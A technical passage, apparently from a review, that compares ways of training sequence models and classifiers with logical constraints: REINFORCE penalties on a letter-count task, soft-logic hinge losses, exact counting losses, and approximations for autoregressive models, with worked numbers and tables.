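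These repairs are slow. Across the parsing experiments, fixing a quarter of the failures took 5 to 7 steps, and fixing 95% took 55 to 84. On the 25,600 role-labelling examples, ordinary decoding took 109 minutes, while gradient-based inference took 288 minutes with a limit of ten steps and 556 with a limit of thirty. Gradient-based inference needs this extra time for every new input, whereas training with the constraint needs extra time only during training.

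### Padding lowers the penalty

Song and Lee use the version introduced earlier, in which az becomes za and bz becomes bbb. They keep the formula but count b's, and use the result as a graded reward in training.

For the input azbzbz, the output zabbb has three b's instead of six, so its penalty is 3² / (6 + 5) = 0.82. The output zazazabbb also has three b's but adds two unwanted za blocks, and its penalty is 3² / (6 + 9) = 0.60. The second output is a worse translation, yet it gets a lower penalty because the output's length is in the denominator. With ten unwanted za blocks instead of two, the penalty would fall to 0.29.

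The formula also penalises too few b's more than too many. The penalty is 0.82 for one bbb block too few and 3² / (6 + 11) = 0.53 for one too many.

Normalising by length does little harm in gradient-based inference, because the penalty only sets the size of each step and the search continues until the count is exact. In training, however, REINFORCE compares the penalties of different outputs. Suppose a model writes zabbb half the time and zazazabbb the other half. The padded output's penalty is below the average of 0.71, so REINFORCE makes it more likely and the short output less likely, although neither has the right count. The task loss discourages padding on labelled examples. Song and Lee don't report output lengths, so their results don't show whether any model learned to pad.

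Several other denominators avoid the problem. The next table shows them applied to the same miscounts, and to a case where the input and output are twice as long and half the b's are missing.

| Penalty | zabbb | zazazabbb | zabbbbbbbbb | Half missing, doubled strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error / (input + output length) | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1.64 |
| Squared error / input length | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
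| Squared error / (input + correct output length) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.29 |
| Squared error / required count squared | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Absolute error / larger of the two counts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The smallest change is to replace the output's length with the correct output's length. This needs no labels in this task, because the input determines the correct length. But the penalty still grows with the string's length, and long inputs therefore dominate a batch.

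Dividing by the square of the required count makes the penalty depend only on the proportion of b's that are missing or extra. This suits a rough target better than an exact one. If the output needs 24 b's and has 23, the penalty is only 1/576, even though the output still fails. The division also needs a special case for inputs without any b's.

The last option seems best for this task. It ignores padding, never exceeds 1, and gives a penalty of 1/24 for one missing b out of 24. The only special case is when both counts are zero, where the penalty must be set to zero. Neither paper compares denominators, so this preference rests on arithmetic, not experiments. A separate choice is whether to divide the log-probability itself by length, as some language-model training does.

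### Keeping the two gradients from conflicting

Song and Lee trained recurrent networks on 6,000 strings of three to six blocks and tested them on strings of three to eight. They compared binary and graded rewards, four ways of choosing outputs to score (the decoded output or one, five or ten random samples) and five ways of combining the constraint gradient with the task gradient. They ran each of the 40 combinations ten times. They left out soft logic because a letter count is very hard to write in it. The constraint loss penalises only outputs that violate the count.

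Two of the five ways use a multiplier that is either fixed or rises from zero during training. The other three use projection, which Song and Lee adapted from continual learning, where a model has to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Projection removes the part of one gradient that would undo progress on the other objective.

Take a model with two weights, a task gradient t = (2, 0) and a constraint gradient c = (−1, 3). Their dot product is −2, and the negative sign means that a descent step on the constraint loss would increase the task loss. To protect the task, the rule replaces c with

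c − (c·t / t·t) t = (−1, 3) + ½(2, 0) = (0, 3).

This is perpendicular to t, so to a first approximation it leaves the task loss unchanged. Protecting the constraint instead projects t, which becomes (1.8, 0.6). Two-way projection makes both changes. If the dot product is positive, the rule changes nothing.

| Method | Combined gradient | Fall in task loss | Fall in constraint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
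| Simple sum | (1, 3) | 2 | 8 |
| Protect the task | (2, 3) | 4 | 7 |
| Protect the constraint | (0.8, 3.6) | 1.6 | 10 |
| Two-way projection | (1.8, 3.6) | 3.6 | 9 |

The falls in loss are first-order estimates per unit of learning rate. In this example, two-way projection reduces both losses more than the simple sum does. In training, Song and Lee compare each new gradient with a stored average of the other objective's past gradients, so the protection depends on how accurate that average is.

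Several of the combinations clearly beat ordinary training:

| Reward | Outputs scored | Combination method | Token accuracy | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Task loss only | 67.26% | 28.89% |
| Graded | 10 samples | Two-way projection | 80.92% | 12.91% |
| Graded | 10 samples | Fixed multiplier | 78.13% | 15.37% |
| Graded | 5 samples | Fixed multiplier | 70.30% | 10.86% |
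| Binary | 1 sample | Protect the task | 75.01% | 10.86% |

Two-way projection with ten samples and a graded reward gave the highest accuracy, 13.7 points above the baseline. The standard deviation over ten runs was 4.2 points, so the gain is unlikely to be noise. Projection may contribute little to it, because a fixed multiplier with the same reward and number of samples came within 2.8 points of the highest accuracy.

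Two very different methods tie for the lowest violation rate, 10.86%. Their standard deviations are above seven points, so neither is reliably better than the most accurate method, which has a violation rate of 12.91%. Picking the lowest of 40 noisy averages also makes the selected methods look better than they are.

The advantage of the graded reward is more consistent. Averaged over the five combination methods, the violation rate with ten samples was 17.5% for graded rewards and 24.6% for binary ones. With five samples, the rates were 14.9% and 26.8%. The length-normalised penalty therefore worked reasonably well in this task despite its flaw, and the size of the miscount seems to be useful information.

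### Collapse when only one output is scored

Some combinations ruined the model. The table gives violation rates when training scored only the decoded output or a single random sample.

| Combination method | Binary, decoded | Graded, decoded | Binary, one sample | Graded, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 29.35% | 30.18% | 18.83% | 22.18% |
| Rising multiplier | 26.93% | 22.92% | 33.55% | 51.79% |
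| Protect the task | 93.87% | 94.17% | 10.86% | 98.86% |
| Protect the constraint | 98.40% | 95.29% | 22.18% | 99.74% |
| Two-way projection | 98.77% | 98.68% | 23.43% | 17.40% |

All six combinations of projection with the decoded output had final violation rates of 94% to 99%, compared with 29% for a model trained without the constraint. Token accuracy in the eight collapsed settings fell to between 44% and 54%. If the two blocks are equally common, a model that output only b's at the right length would score about 60%.

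Song and Lee don't explain the collapse. One plausible explanation, inferred only from the loss function, is that the penalty doesn't identify a better output. For a decoded output ŷ with the wrong count, the constraint loss is g(ŷ) log p(ŷ|x). Training can always reduce this loss by making ŷ less likely, since a log-probability has no lower limit. If the next most likely string also has the wrong count, training then lowers its probability too. Most strings have the wrong count, so training can spread the probability over many bad outputs without finding a good one.

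If every output violated the constraint equally, the updates from penalising random samples would cancel on average. Penalising the decoded output always lowers the probability of the likeliest string, so it would keep flattening the distribution even though no other string violated the constraint less.

However, the decoded output can't become arbitrarily unlikely. With three letters and an end marker, the most likely symbol at each position has a probability of at least ¼, so a greedy output of eight symbols has a probability of at least 1/65,536. The damage would come from flattening the whole distribution, and it would occur long before any log-probability approached minus infinity.

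This can't be the whole explanation, because training with the fixed multiplier used the same decoded outputs and didn't collapse. The difference may be the strength of the penalty. Song and Lee's pseudocode for projection has no multiplier, so the constraint gradient is applied at full size. Projection changes its direction but hardly limits its length. In the two-weight example, a constraint gradient of (−1, 300) would become (0, 300) and overwhelm the task gradient of (2, 0).

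Large penalties may also explain the collapses with one graded sample. For an input of six bz blocks, an empty output has a penalty of 18² / 12 = 27, whereas the binary penalty is always 1. Averaging five or ten samples dampens such extremes, and a denominator that keeps the penalty below 1 would too. But two-way projection did not collapse with one graded sample, which this explanation doesn't predict. With the rising multiplier, the standard deviation was 34.5 points, which suggests some runs collapsed and others did not.

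### Can a model learn from failures alone?

Language models trained only on their failures often improve, so penalties don't always flatten a model's probabilities until it produces nonsense. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, penalties alone raised accuracy in mathematics almost as much as GRPO did. The entropy of the model's outputs, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, stayed close to its original level throughout training.

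Zhu and colleagues' method differs from Song and Lee's in ways that limit the damage. It penalises random samples, and its loss uses the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model generated it. The downward push on the token weakens as this ratio falls, and once the token has lost 20% of its probability, clipping stops the push until the next batch. Even so, performance declined after hundreds of steps. Adding the correct answers with a tenth of the weight prevented this. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also concludes that training needs both signals.

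Penalties are most dangerous when training reuses old samples. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) show in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that the objective then has no upper limit, because the model can keep gaining by driving a stored failure's probability towards zero. The danger is smaller with fresh samples because an unlikely output rarely appears again. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school mathematics with plain REINFORCE, it lost substantial accuracy as it moved away from the model that had produced the data. Their remedy multiplies each penalty by the ratio of the output's current probability to its original probability, capped at 1, so the penalty shrinks as the failure becomes rare.

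The balance between rewards and penalties matters as well. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, analyse a model that repeatedly trains on fixed good and bad samples. If ρ is the total weight of the penalties divided by that of the rewards, the model settles at

m₊ + ρ/(1 − ρ) × (m₊ − m₋),

where m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the good and bad samples. Suppose a token appears in 80% of the good samples and 70% of the bad ones. At ρ = 0.5, the model settles on a probability of 90% for that token. At ρ = 0.75 the formula gives 110%, which is impossible, so the model never settles. Once the penalties outweigh the rewards, no stable solution exists at all. The letter-count models decode or sample new outputs at every step, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. It does show how a modest penalty can help while a larger one of the same kind prevents training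 from settling, which fits the suspicion about the missing multiplier.

Researchers also disagree about where the lost probability goes. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which penalties mostly benefit tokens that are already likely and so reduce diversity. Zhu and colleagues start from the same gradient but argue that it preserves diversity. Both can be right, depending on which token training penalises. Consider three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and take one descent step of size 1 on the log-probability of the penalised token:

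| Penalised token | New probabilities |
|---|---|
| The likeliest | 0.44, 0.44, 0.12 |
| The least likely | 0.71, 0.26, 0.03 |

Penalising the likeliest token evens out the distribution. Penalising the least likely token raises the probability of the likeliest and lowers that of the second most likely, even though the second was not penalised. Training on decoded outputs always penalises the likeliest choice, so if that is what ruined the letter-count models, they probably became too random rather than too repetitive. Song and Lee could have tested this by measuring entropy.

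Xu, He and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with a loose constraint in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. They trained language models on logic puzzles about assigning features to houses. The checker tested only the format and the allowed values, not the clues, so it could prove an answer wrong, but passing was little evidence that the answer was right. Before training, 73% of the passing answers from their four-billion-parameter model were wrong.

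Xu and colleagues penalise only the failures and add two safeguards. They weaken the penalty on an answer as it becomes less likely than it was under the original model. They also multiply each penalty by the share of the puzzle's 16 samples that pass the check. If four pass, the penalty has a quarter of its strength, and if none pass, it is zero, because the model has produced no acceptable answer to move towards.

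With this method, the four-billion-parameter model solved 79.4% of the puzzles in at least one of 16 tries, compared with 71.3% before training and 74.4% with GRPO. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 56.3% to 66.3%, but only to 61.9% without the weighting by passing samples. Training and testing used the same puzzles, although the models never saw the correct answers. Entropy could still grow out of control by the end of long runs, and Xu and colleagues evaluated the last checkpoint saved before that happened.

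Their weighting would have prevented the updates that apparently ruined the letter-count models. When training scores only one decoded output and that output fails, the share of passing outputs is zero, so the penalty is also zero.

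## Writing a counting constraint in probabilistic soft logic

Probabilistic soft logic (PSL) can state the letter count in one line, although Song and Lee found the count too intricate to write in soft logic, which they used for their other two tasks. It is harder to work out what that line measures and where its probabilities come from.

### From a rule to a hinge penalty

Soft logic replaces true and false with truth values between 0 and 1. For a neural network, the truth value of "this book is science fiction" is usually the probability the model assigns to that label. Connectives such as "and" become arithmetic operations on these values. The table gives three common versions, with the results for a = 0.7 and b = 0.4 in brackets.

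| Connective | Łukasiewicz | Product | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a (0.3) | 1 − a (0.3) | 1 − a (0.3) |
| a and b | max(0, a + b − 1) (0.1) | ab (0.28) | min(a, b) (0.4) |
| a or b | min(1, a + b) (1) | a + b − ab (0.82) | max(a, b) (0.7) |
| a implies b | min(1, 1 − a + b) (0.7) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a (0.57) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b (0.4) |

All three match ordinary logic when a and b are exactly 0 or 1. In between they can differ widely.

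PSL in the strict sense uses the Łukasiewicz version. Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2017), in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, define a logical rule as a clause, which is a list of statements or negated statements joined by "or". An implication qualifies, because "a implies b" means "not a, or b". In an example from Song and Lee, a model that labels a book science fiction must also label it fiction. If the two probabilities are s and f, the rule has truth value min(1, 1 − s + f), and its penalty is the distance from full truth:

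max(0, s − f).

This function is called a hinge because it stays at zero while the rule holds and then rises in a straight line. At s = 0.7 and f = 0.4 the penalty is 0.3, and a descent step lowers s and raises f at the same rate. For a clause of any length, the penalty is

max(0, 1 − sum of the truth values of its parts),

where a negated statement contributes one minus its value. Each rule can have a weight, and squaring the hinge makes large violations count for more.

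Full probabilistic soft logic uses these penalties to define a probability distribution over all the soft truth values, and a solver finds the most probable ones. In *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2026) attach such a solver to a neural network and reformulate the solver's problem so that gradients can pass through the solution. Papers on constraint training often use only the penalty, or only the idea of soft connectives. Song and Lee call their loss PSL, but their experiments used the Gödel connectives, with max(1 − a, b) for implication.

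The plain hinge is a crude training signal because its slope with respect to a single probability is normally plus or minus one, however badly the model breaks the rule. Pryor, Yuan and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Using Domain Knowledge to Guide Dialog Structure Induction via Neural Probabilistic Soft Logic* and take a logarithm instead, which makes the gradient larger when the rule's truth value is low. But their gradient is still zero when the truth value is exactly zero, which is common for the counting formula below.

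### A disjunction over every triple

Song and Lee illustrate the difficulty with a fragment of their constraint, which says that if the input has one b, the output should have three. For each input position i that holds a b, their formula requires b's at some three output positions j₁ < j₂ < j₃. Expressing "some" takes a disjunction with one term for every triple of output positions. Their longest test strings have eight blocks and need up to 24 output letters, which gives 24 × 23 × 22 / 6 = 2,024 triples. They conclude that even this partial version requires too much computation.

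The formula is also weaker than the rule it is meant to express. It requires at least three b's in the output but sets no upper limit, so an output with four or twenty b's also satisfies it. A second b in the input adds no further requirement, because each input b requires the same disjunction to hold. For the input azbzbz, which needs six b's, the output bbb satisfies the formula.

The 2,024 short terms for this fragment are little work for a modern processor, but the number of terms grows quickly. The correct output for a string with four az and four bz blocks has 20 letters, 12 of them b's, and there are 125,970 ways to place 12 b's in 20 positions.

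A shorter version of the same fragment uses the fact that at least three of 24 letters are b's exactly when every set of 22 positions includes a b. There are only 276 such sets, and each gives one clause, so this version also fits PSL's definition of a logical rule, which a disjunction of triples does not. Capping the count at three takes another 10,626 clauses, one for each set of four positions, requiring that the set include a letter other than b.

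In ordinary logic, the two versions of "at least three" are interchangeable. In soft logic they aren't. Take six output positions, each a b with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The true probability of at least three b's is 42/64, or 0.66. The soft truth values are:

| Connectives | Some three positions all hold b's | Every four positions include a b |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 1 |
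| Product | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Gödel | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the Łukasiewicz connectives, when every probability is 0.5, the version built from triples is completely false and the version built from clauses is completely true, so both have zero gradient. A conjunction of three statements has the value max(0, sum − 2), which is zero unless the probabilities average more than two thirds. At 0.5 every triple is therefore zero, and small changes leave it at zero. A clause is fully satisfied when its probabilities sum to at least 1. Four probabilities of 0.5 sum to 2, so there is no penalty, and small changes don't create one.

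The product version goes wrong because it treats overlapping triples as independent events. Its gradient is nonzero, but with the triple formula it always favours more b's, so it would push the model past three.

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, object to soft connectives in general because the result depends on how the formula is written and has no sound interpretation as a probability. A result from Bach and colleagues partly addresses this objection for PSL. They show that, for clauses, minimising the hinge penalties is equivalent to a known relaxation of the problem of maximising the total weight of satisfied clauses. Rounding the relaxation's solution to true and false achieves, on average, at least three quarters of the maximum possible weight.

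That guarantee is of little use for a count. Expressing "exactly three of six" requires 30 clauses, and random letters satisfy each one with probability 15/16. On average 94% of the clauses hold, but the count is right in only 31% of outputs.

### One equation for the whole count

PSL also has arithmetic rules, which Song and Lee's example doesn't use. An arithmetic rule relates two weighted sums of truth values by an equality or inequality. In the notation of Bach and colleagues, a plus sign in front of a variable means "sum over all its values", so that Label(X, +L) = 1 requires the label values of each item to add up to one. The letter count becomes

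OutputB(+J) = 3 InputB(+I),

where J runs over the output positions and I over the input positions. This is the complete constraint, for inputs with any number of b's.

If the rule has a weight, PSL turns the equality into two hinges, one for each direction, which sum to the penalty |Σpⱼ − k|, where pⱼ is the probability of a b at position j and k is the required count. Computing this for 24 positions takes about two dozen additions. A count is linear, and Song and Lee list linear constraints among those that PSL can handle directly. *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints* (2024) uses counting constraints as its basic form of rule because they are easy to turn into arithmetic.

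But the equation applies to the expected count, so a model can satisfy it without assigning high probability to any one output. In the example with six positions at 0.5, the expected count is exactly 3 and the penalty is zero. Yet only 20 of the 64 equally likely outputs have three b's, so the probability of a correct count is 0.3125, and the average miscount is 0.94 letters. Making the rule a hard constraint does not help, because six values of 0.5 satisfy the equation exactly.

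The penalty still helps correct systematic errors. If all six probabilities are 0.9, the expected count is 5.4 and the penalty pushes every probability down. It stops working once the expected count is right, however much the actual count varies around it.

Penalizing the average squared miscount fixes part of this problem. For independent positions, it equals (Σpⱼ − k)² + Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ), where the second term is the variance that the linear rule ignores. The variance is 1.5 at the undecided point and falls to zero only when every position is certain. This penalty is no longer a linear rule or a hinge, but it takes hardly any more computation.

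### The exact probability of a count

For independent positions there is no need to approximate at all. Shukla, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning*, compute the probability of exactly k b's by reading the positions one at a time and keeping track of the count so far. There are two ways to have m b's after position i. Either there were m − 1 before and this letter is a b, or there were already m and it isn't:

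P(i, m) = P(i−1, m−1) pᵢ + P(i−1, m) (1 − pᵢ).

Their worked example has three positions with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

| Positions read | No b's | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | | |
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| First two | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | |
| All three | 0.504 | 0.398 | 0.092 | 0.006 |

The 0.26, for example, is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8. The loss is the negative logarithm of the entry for the required count, k, and every step is differentiable. For n positions, the computation grows in proportion to n × k, or n² for all the counts at once. For 12 b's in 20 positions, the table has at most 260 entries, compared with 125,970 possible placements.

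Shukla and colleagues developed this loss for data with incomplete labels, such as infection rates by county, where we know how many people in a group are positive but not which ones. It also works for any other rule about the number of labels, including a range of allowed counts.

The negative log-probability of satisfying a constraint is called a semantic loss. Computing it can be intractable for arbitrary constraints because the general problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Ahmed and colleagues note that a Sudoku grid has 6.67 × 10²¹ valid solutions. The loss is easy to compute for a constraint on letter counts because all the outputs with the same number of b's so far can share one table entry.

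An exact loss can still have no gradient. Raising pᵢ helps if the other positions are more likely to contain k − 1 b's than k, so the slope is

∂P(count = k)/∂pᵢ = P(others = k−1) − P(others = k).

With all six positions at 0.5, the other five are as likely to contain two b's as three, with probability 10/32 each. The slope is therefore zero, although 69% of outputs have the wrong count. In the next table, the probabilities move away from 0.5 while the expected count stays at 3. The last column gives the slope for one of the three more likely positions.

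| Probabilities of a b | Linear penalty | Triple formula, Łukasiewicz | P(exactly three) | Slope of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Three at 0.6, three at 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Three at 0.9, three at 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Three at 1, three at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the three losses, only the exact loss has a gradient in the second row, and it is weak. The loss falls as the predictions concentrate on particular positions, but while the predictions are the same at every position, it doesn't favour one set of three over another. Labelled examples show where the b's belong, but an unlabelled input at this symmetric point doesn't provide that information.

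REINFORCE's average gradient is also zero here, because it estimates the slope of the same probability, but its individual samples aren't zero. If the model draws five b's and one other letter, the penalty lowers the probability of b at five positions and raises it at the other, so the positions are no longer alike. The noise that usually slows REINFORCE down helps in this case, although chance determines which positions become more likely to contain a b.

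### When each letter depends on the earlier ones

Every method so far needs a network that supplies one probability per position. A role labeller does this by computing a separate distribution over tags for each word, but the letter-count model doesn't. Song and Lee used a sequence-to-sequence network, which normally generates one letter at a time and chooses each based on the ones before. Models that work this way, including language models, are called autoregressive.

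Two small models show the problem. Each writes two letters, and the constraint requires exactly one b. The first model writes aa or bb and the second writes ab or ba, with each string having probability 0.5. In both models, each position holds a b half the time, so Shukla and colleagues' table gives a probability of 0.5 for the correct count, although the first model never satisfies the constraint and the second always does. The linear penalty is zero for both because it uses the expected count, which is 1 in each case. That expected count is accurate, since averages add up whether or not the letters are independent, but it can't distinguish the two models.

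Even the probability of a "b" at one position is hard to compute for longer outputs, because it requires a sum over everything the model might have written earlier. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) uses the probability that a text ends in the word "love" as an example. If the words are independent, this takes one lookup, but an autoregressive model requires adding up the probabilities of roughly as many sequences as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length.

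One shortcut is to sample a single output and use the probabilities the model computed while generating it. If training treats the sampled letters as fixed, the gradient is biased because it omits the effect of early letters on later ones. In the first model, let q be the probability that the first letter is a b. The second letter copies the first, so the expected count is 2q and its slope with respect to q is 2. With the sample fixed, the second letter's probability is 0 or 1 regardless of q, so the computed slope is only 1. In the second model, the expected count is always 1, so the true slope is 0, but the shortcut again gives 1.

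REINFORCE doesn't have this problem, because it works with the log-probability of the complete sampled output, which an autoregressive model provides exactly.

### Approximations for autoregressive models

One way around the problem is to assume independence only in the neighbourhood of a sample. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, proceed as follows:

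1. Sample an output from the model.
2. At each position in turn, substitute every possible token and leave the rest of the output unchanged.
3. Score all these variants with the model, and normalise the scores at each position. This gives the probability of each token there, given all the other tokens.
4. Treat these probabilities as independent, and compute the exact probability that the constraint holds.
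5. Use the negative logarithm as the loss.

Step 4 can use any method for independent outputs, including the counting table. Suppose a two-letter model gives aa and bb a probability of 0.49 each, and ab and ba 0.01 each. The true probability of exactly one b is 0.02. Around the sample aa, each letter is b with probability 0.02, so the estimate is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.039. The average over all samples is about 0.058, which is almost three times the true value but much closer than the 0.5 we would get by treating the two positions as independent from the start.

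The variants take a lot of computation. An output of 24 letters over an alphabet of three needs 72 of them, but 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need a million if computed naively. The estimate is also strictly local. Ahmed and colleagues measured an entropy of 35 bits for the local distribution of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, compared with 81 bits for the model itself, so the local distribution covers only a small part of what the model can write.

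The loss still helped on all three tasks. On Sudoku puzzles with ten missing entries, a recurrent network solved 28.2% with the loss and 22.4% without it. On finding the cheapest path across a game map, the loss raised the share of valid paths from 76.6% to 79.0% and the share of optimal ones from 62% to 66%. The choice of model affected validity on the maps more than the loss did. A network that predicted all parts of the path independently produced valid paths only 56.9% of the time, or 61.2% with an exact semantic loss, so giving up dependence between outputs to make the constraint computable would have produced fewer valid paths.

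For GPT-2, the constraint was a list of banned words. Ahmed and colleagues added their loss to an existing method that trains the model on its own non-toxic text. The share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 14.1% to 9.8%, and the model's fit to ordinary text improved slightly. Blocking the same words during generation left the original GPT-2 at 27.9%.

*Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (Mezini, Umili and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the sampling differentiable. Its model predicts the remaining steps of business processes under rules such as "every a must eventually be followed by b". A program first converts the rule into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. The model then generates sequences with the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which adds random noise to the log-probabilities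 and replaces the choice of the largest with a smooth approximation. A soft version of the automaton reads these approximate symbols, so the gradient can pass back through both the automaton and the sampling step.

A letter count fits this scheme well. To check for exactly 12 b's, an automaton needs 14 states, one for each count from 0 to 12 and one for "too many". Mezini and colleagues call the last a failing state, because no continuation can repair the output. They offer a local loss that uses failing states to give feedback at every step, and a global loss that is computed only on complete sequences. A surplus b would trigger the local loss at once, but a missing b shows up only at the end, so the full constraint needs the global loss. This is slower because training must generate whole sequences.

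Both losses improved accuracy and compliance with the rules on three real datasets. However, the method needs a differentiable automaton, so it can't use just any program as a checker, and its gradient is only approximate because the symbols are blurred. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) extend the method to transformers that plan an agent's movements in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, and report better constraint satisfaction with competitive rewards. They also observe that most methods enforce such constraints when the model generates its output, and few do so during training.

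Many of those generation-time methods do the calculation with a hidden Markov model instead of the language model. This is a simpler sequence model in which each token depends only on a hidden state with a limited number of values. The counting table still works if it keeps a separate entry for each combination of count and hidden state. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that such models give the probability of a logical constraint efficiently, whereas for autoregressive models this probability is often provably hard even to approximate. However, the hidden Markov model may imitate the language model poorly. In *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025), one trained to copy GPT-2-large failed to capture how the continuation depends on the preceding text.

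Constraints that a program can check token by token allow an exact calculation after all. Kim (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Training*, splits the ordinary training loss at each step into two parts. If S is the set of tokens that the constraint allows next, and y is the correct token, then

−log p(y) = −log p(S) − log(p(y)/p(S)).

The first part, a constraint loss, penalises probability on forbidden tokens. The second measures the choice among the allowed tokens. If the correct token has probability 0.3, another allowed token 0.3 and a forbidden token 0.4, the total loss is 1.204, with 0.511 from the first part and 0.693 from the second.

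A letter count qualifies because the end marker is forbidden until the last permitted b, and another b is forbidden after it. The split assumes no independence, since it uses only the model's next-token probabilities for a given beginning. But the split also shows that supervised training already includes this constraint loss for every correct training output, so adding the loss again only increases its weight. The loss would supply new information on beginnings that the model writes itself, where no correct answer exists.

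Kim draws the opposite conclusion and drops the constraint part. If a filter will block forbidden tokens during generation, the model need not learn to avoid them. Kim tested this on small transformers with an artificial programming language in which a statement could use 12 of 61 variable names. Models trained this way came within 0.0004 of the best possible loss once the layer feeding the output had a width of 11. With ordinary training, the loss stayed more than 0.8 above the best possible at every width below 24. The same filter would make every finished letter-count output contain the right number of b's, although they could still be in the wrong places.

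The standard method still assumes independence. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) uses this assumption to define its semantic loss, with constraints that language models translate from text into logic. When the translations were equivalent to the correct formula, the loss changed F1 by 0.00 to 0.02 on average, with larger gains of 0.11 to 0.15 on Sudoku.

### Expressiveness, cost and relaxation

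One arithmetic rule in PSL states the whole letter-count constraint, so limited expressiveness is not what rules PSL out here. Expressiveness does limit PSL when a checker exists only as a program, such as a compiler, and Song and Lee are right that PSL is of no use in those cases.

The method they describe requires so much computation because of how they encode the constraint. If the outputs are independent, a table of a few hundred entries can replace the list of placements. If the outputs are autoregressive, heavy computation is generally unavoidable, because the exact probability depends on how the letters vary together. Given the network they used, this is the best reason to leave soft logic out of their experiment, but they don't give it.

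The relaxation causes a different kind of error, which faster computation can't fix. The linear rule is complete and takes little compute, but a model can satisfy it perfectly while getting the count wrong 69% of the time. The rule could still help correct the average count early in training. Once the average is right and the remaining errors come from variation around it, training could switch to REINFORCE on complete outputs.

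## Consistency rules for classifiers: soft logic, sampling and solvers compared

Soft logic is awkward for counting letters, but it handles simple rules about labels as easily as REINFORCE does, so the two can be compared directly. Song and Lee did this on semantic role labelling and on natural language inference. In the second task, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. "A man is playing a guitar" entails "a man is playing an instrument" and contradicts "nobody is playing music". The classifier labels each pair separately, so it can predict that sentence A contradicts B but that B doesn't contradict A. Five rules describe consistent labels:

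1. Every sentence entails itself.
2. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A.
3. If A entails B, then B does not contradict A.
4. If A is neutral towards B, then B does not contradict A.
5. If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C.

The paper prints the conclusion of the last rule as "A entails A", presumably a misprint. Rules 3 and 4 together are equivalent to rule 2, because each pair gets exactly one of three labels. A checker could therefore drop rules 3 and 4. But in soft logic, each rule adds its own penalty, so the repetition gives extra weight to the symmetry of contradiction.

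For role labelling, Song and Lee took the rule against duplicate core roles from *Structured Tuning for Semantic Role Labeling* (2020). That paper notes that such constraints were long central to the field and were often enforced with integer programming solvers. The constraints seem to have become less important once neural networks learned the task end to end.

### Which label caused the violation

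Song and Lee argue that soft logic gives more detailed feedback than a reward for the whole output. Under their rule, a book labelled science fiction must also be labelled fiction. In this example, those labels again have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, and we add a label that the rule doesn't mention, "illustrated", with a probability of 0.5. In a random sample, the book is labelled as science fiction and illustrated but not as fiction. The next table shows how one descent step of size 1 changes each label's logit.

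| Method | Science fiction | Fiction | Illustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, this sample | −0.30 | +0.40 | −0.50 |
| REINFORCE, average over all samples | −0.13 | +0.17 | 0 |
| Soft logic, hinge penalty | −0.21 | +0.24 | 0 |

With a single sample, REINFORCE changes the irrelevant label the most. Other samples push that label the other way, so the error averages out only over many samples. Soft logic changes just the two labels in the rule, always in the right direction.

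However, the hinge penalty is zero when both labels have a probability of 0.5, even though independent random draws would break the rule a quarter of the time. This matters if the model's outputs are random samples, but not if the model assigns every label above a fixed threshold, because "fiction" then passes whenever "science fiction" does.

### Sixty-five ways to train on the same rules

Song and Lee varied the same three choices as in the letter-count task: the type of loss, the outputs examined for violations, and the way of combining the constraint loss with the task loss. They added soft logic as a third type of loss, alongside the binary and graded rewards. Soft logic can use the decoded output or random samples, as REINFORCE does, or the probabilities of all labels at once, which Song and Lee call the exhaustive strategy. They trained ten models with each of the 65 resulting combinations.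 For entailment, they froze the weights of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and added two trainable layers on top. They trained these layers on 20% of SNLI, a standard collection of labelled sentence pairs, and on some unlabelled pairs. Without constraint training, the models had an accuracy of 65.14% and a violation rate of 20.81%. The table gives the violation rates with one and ten samples.

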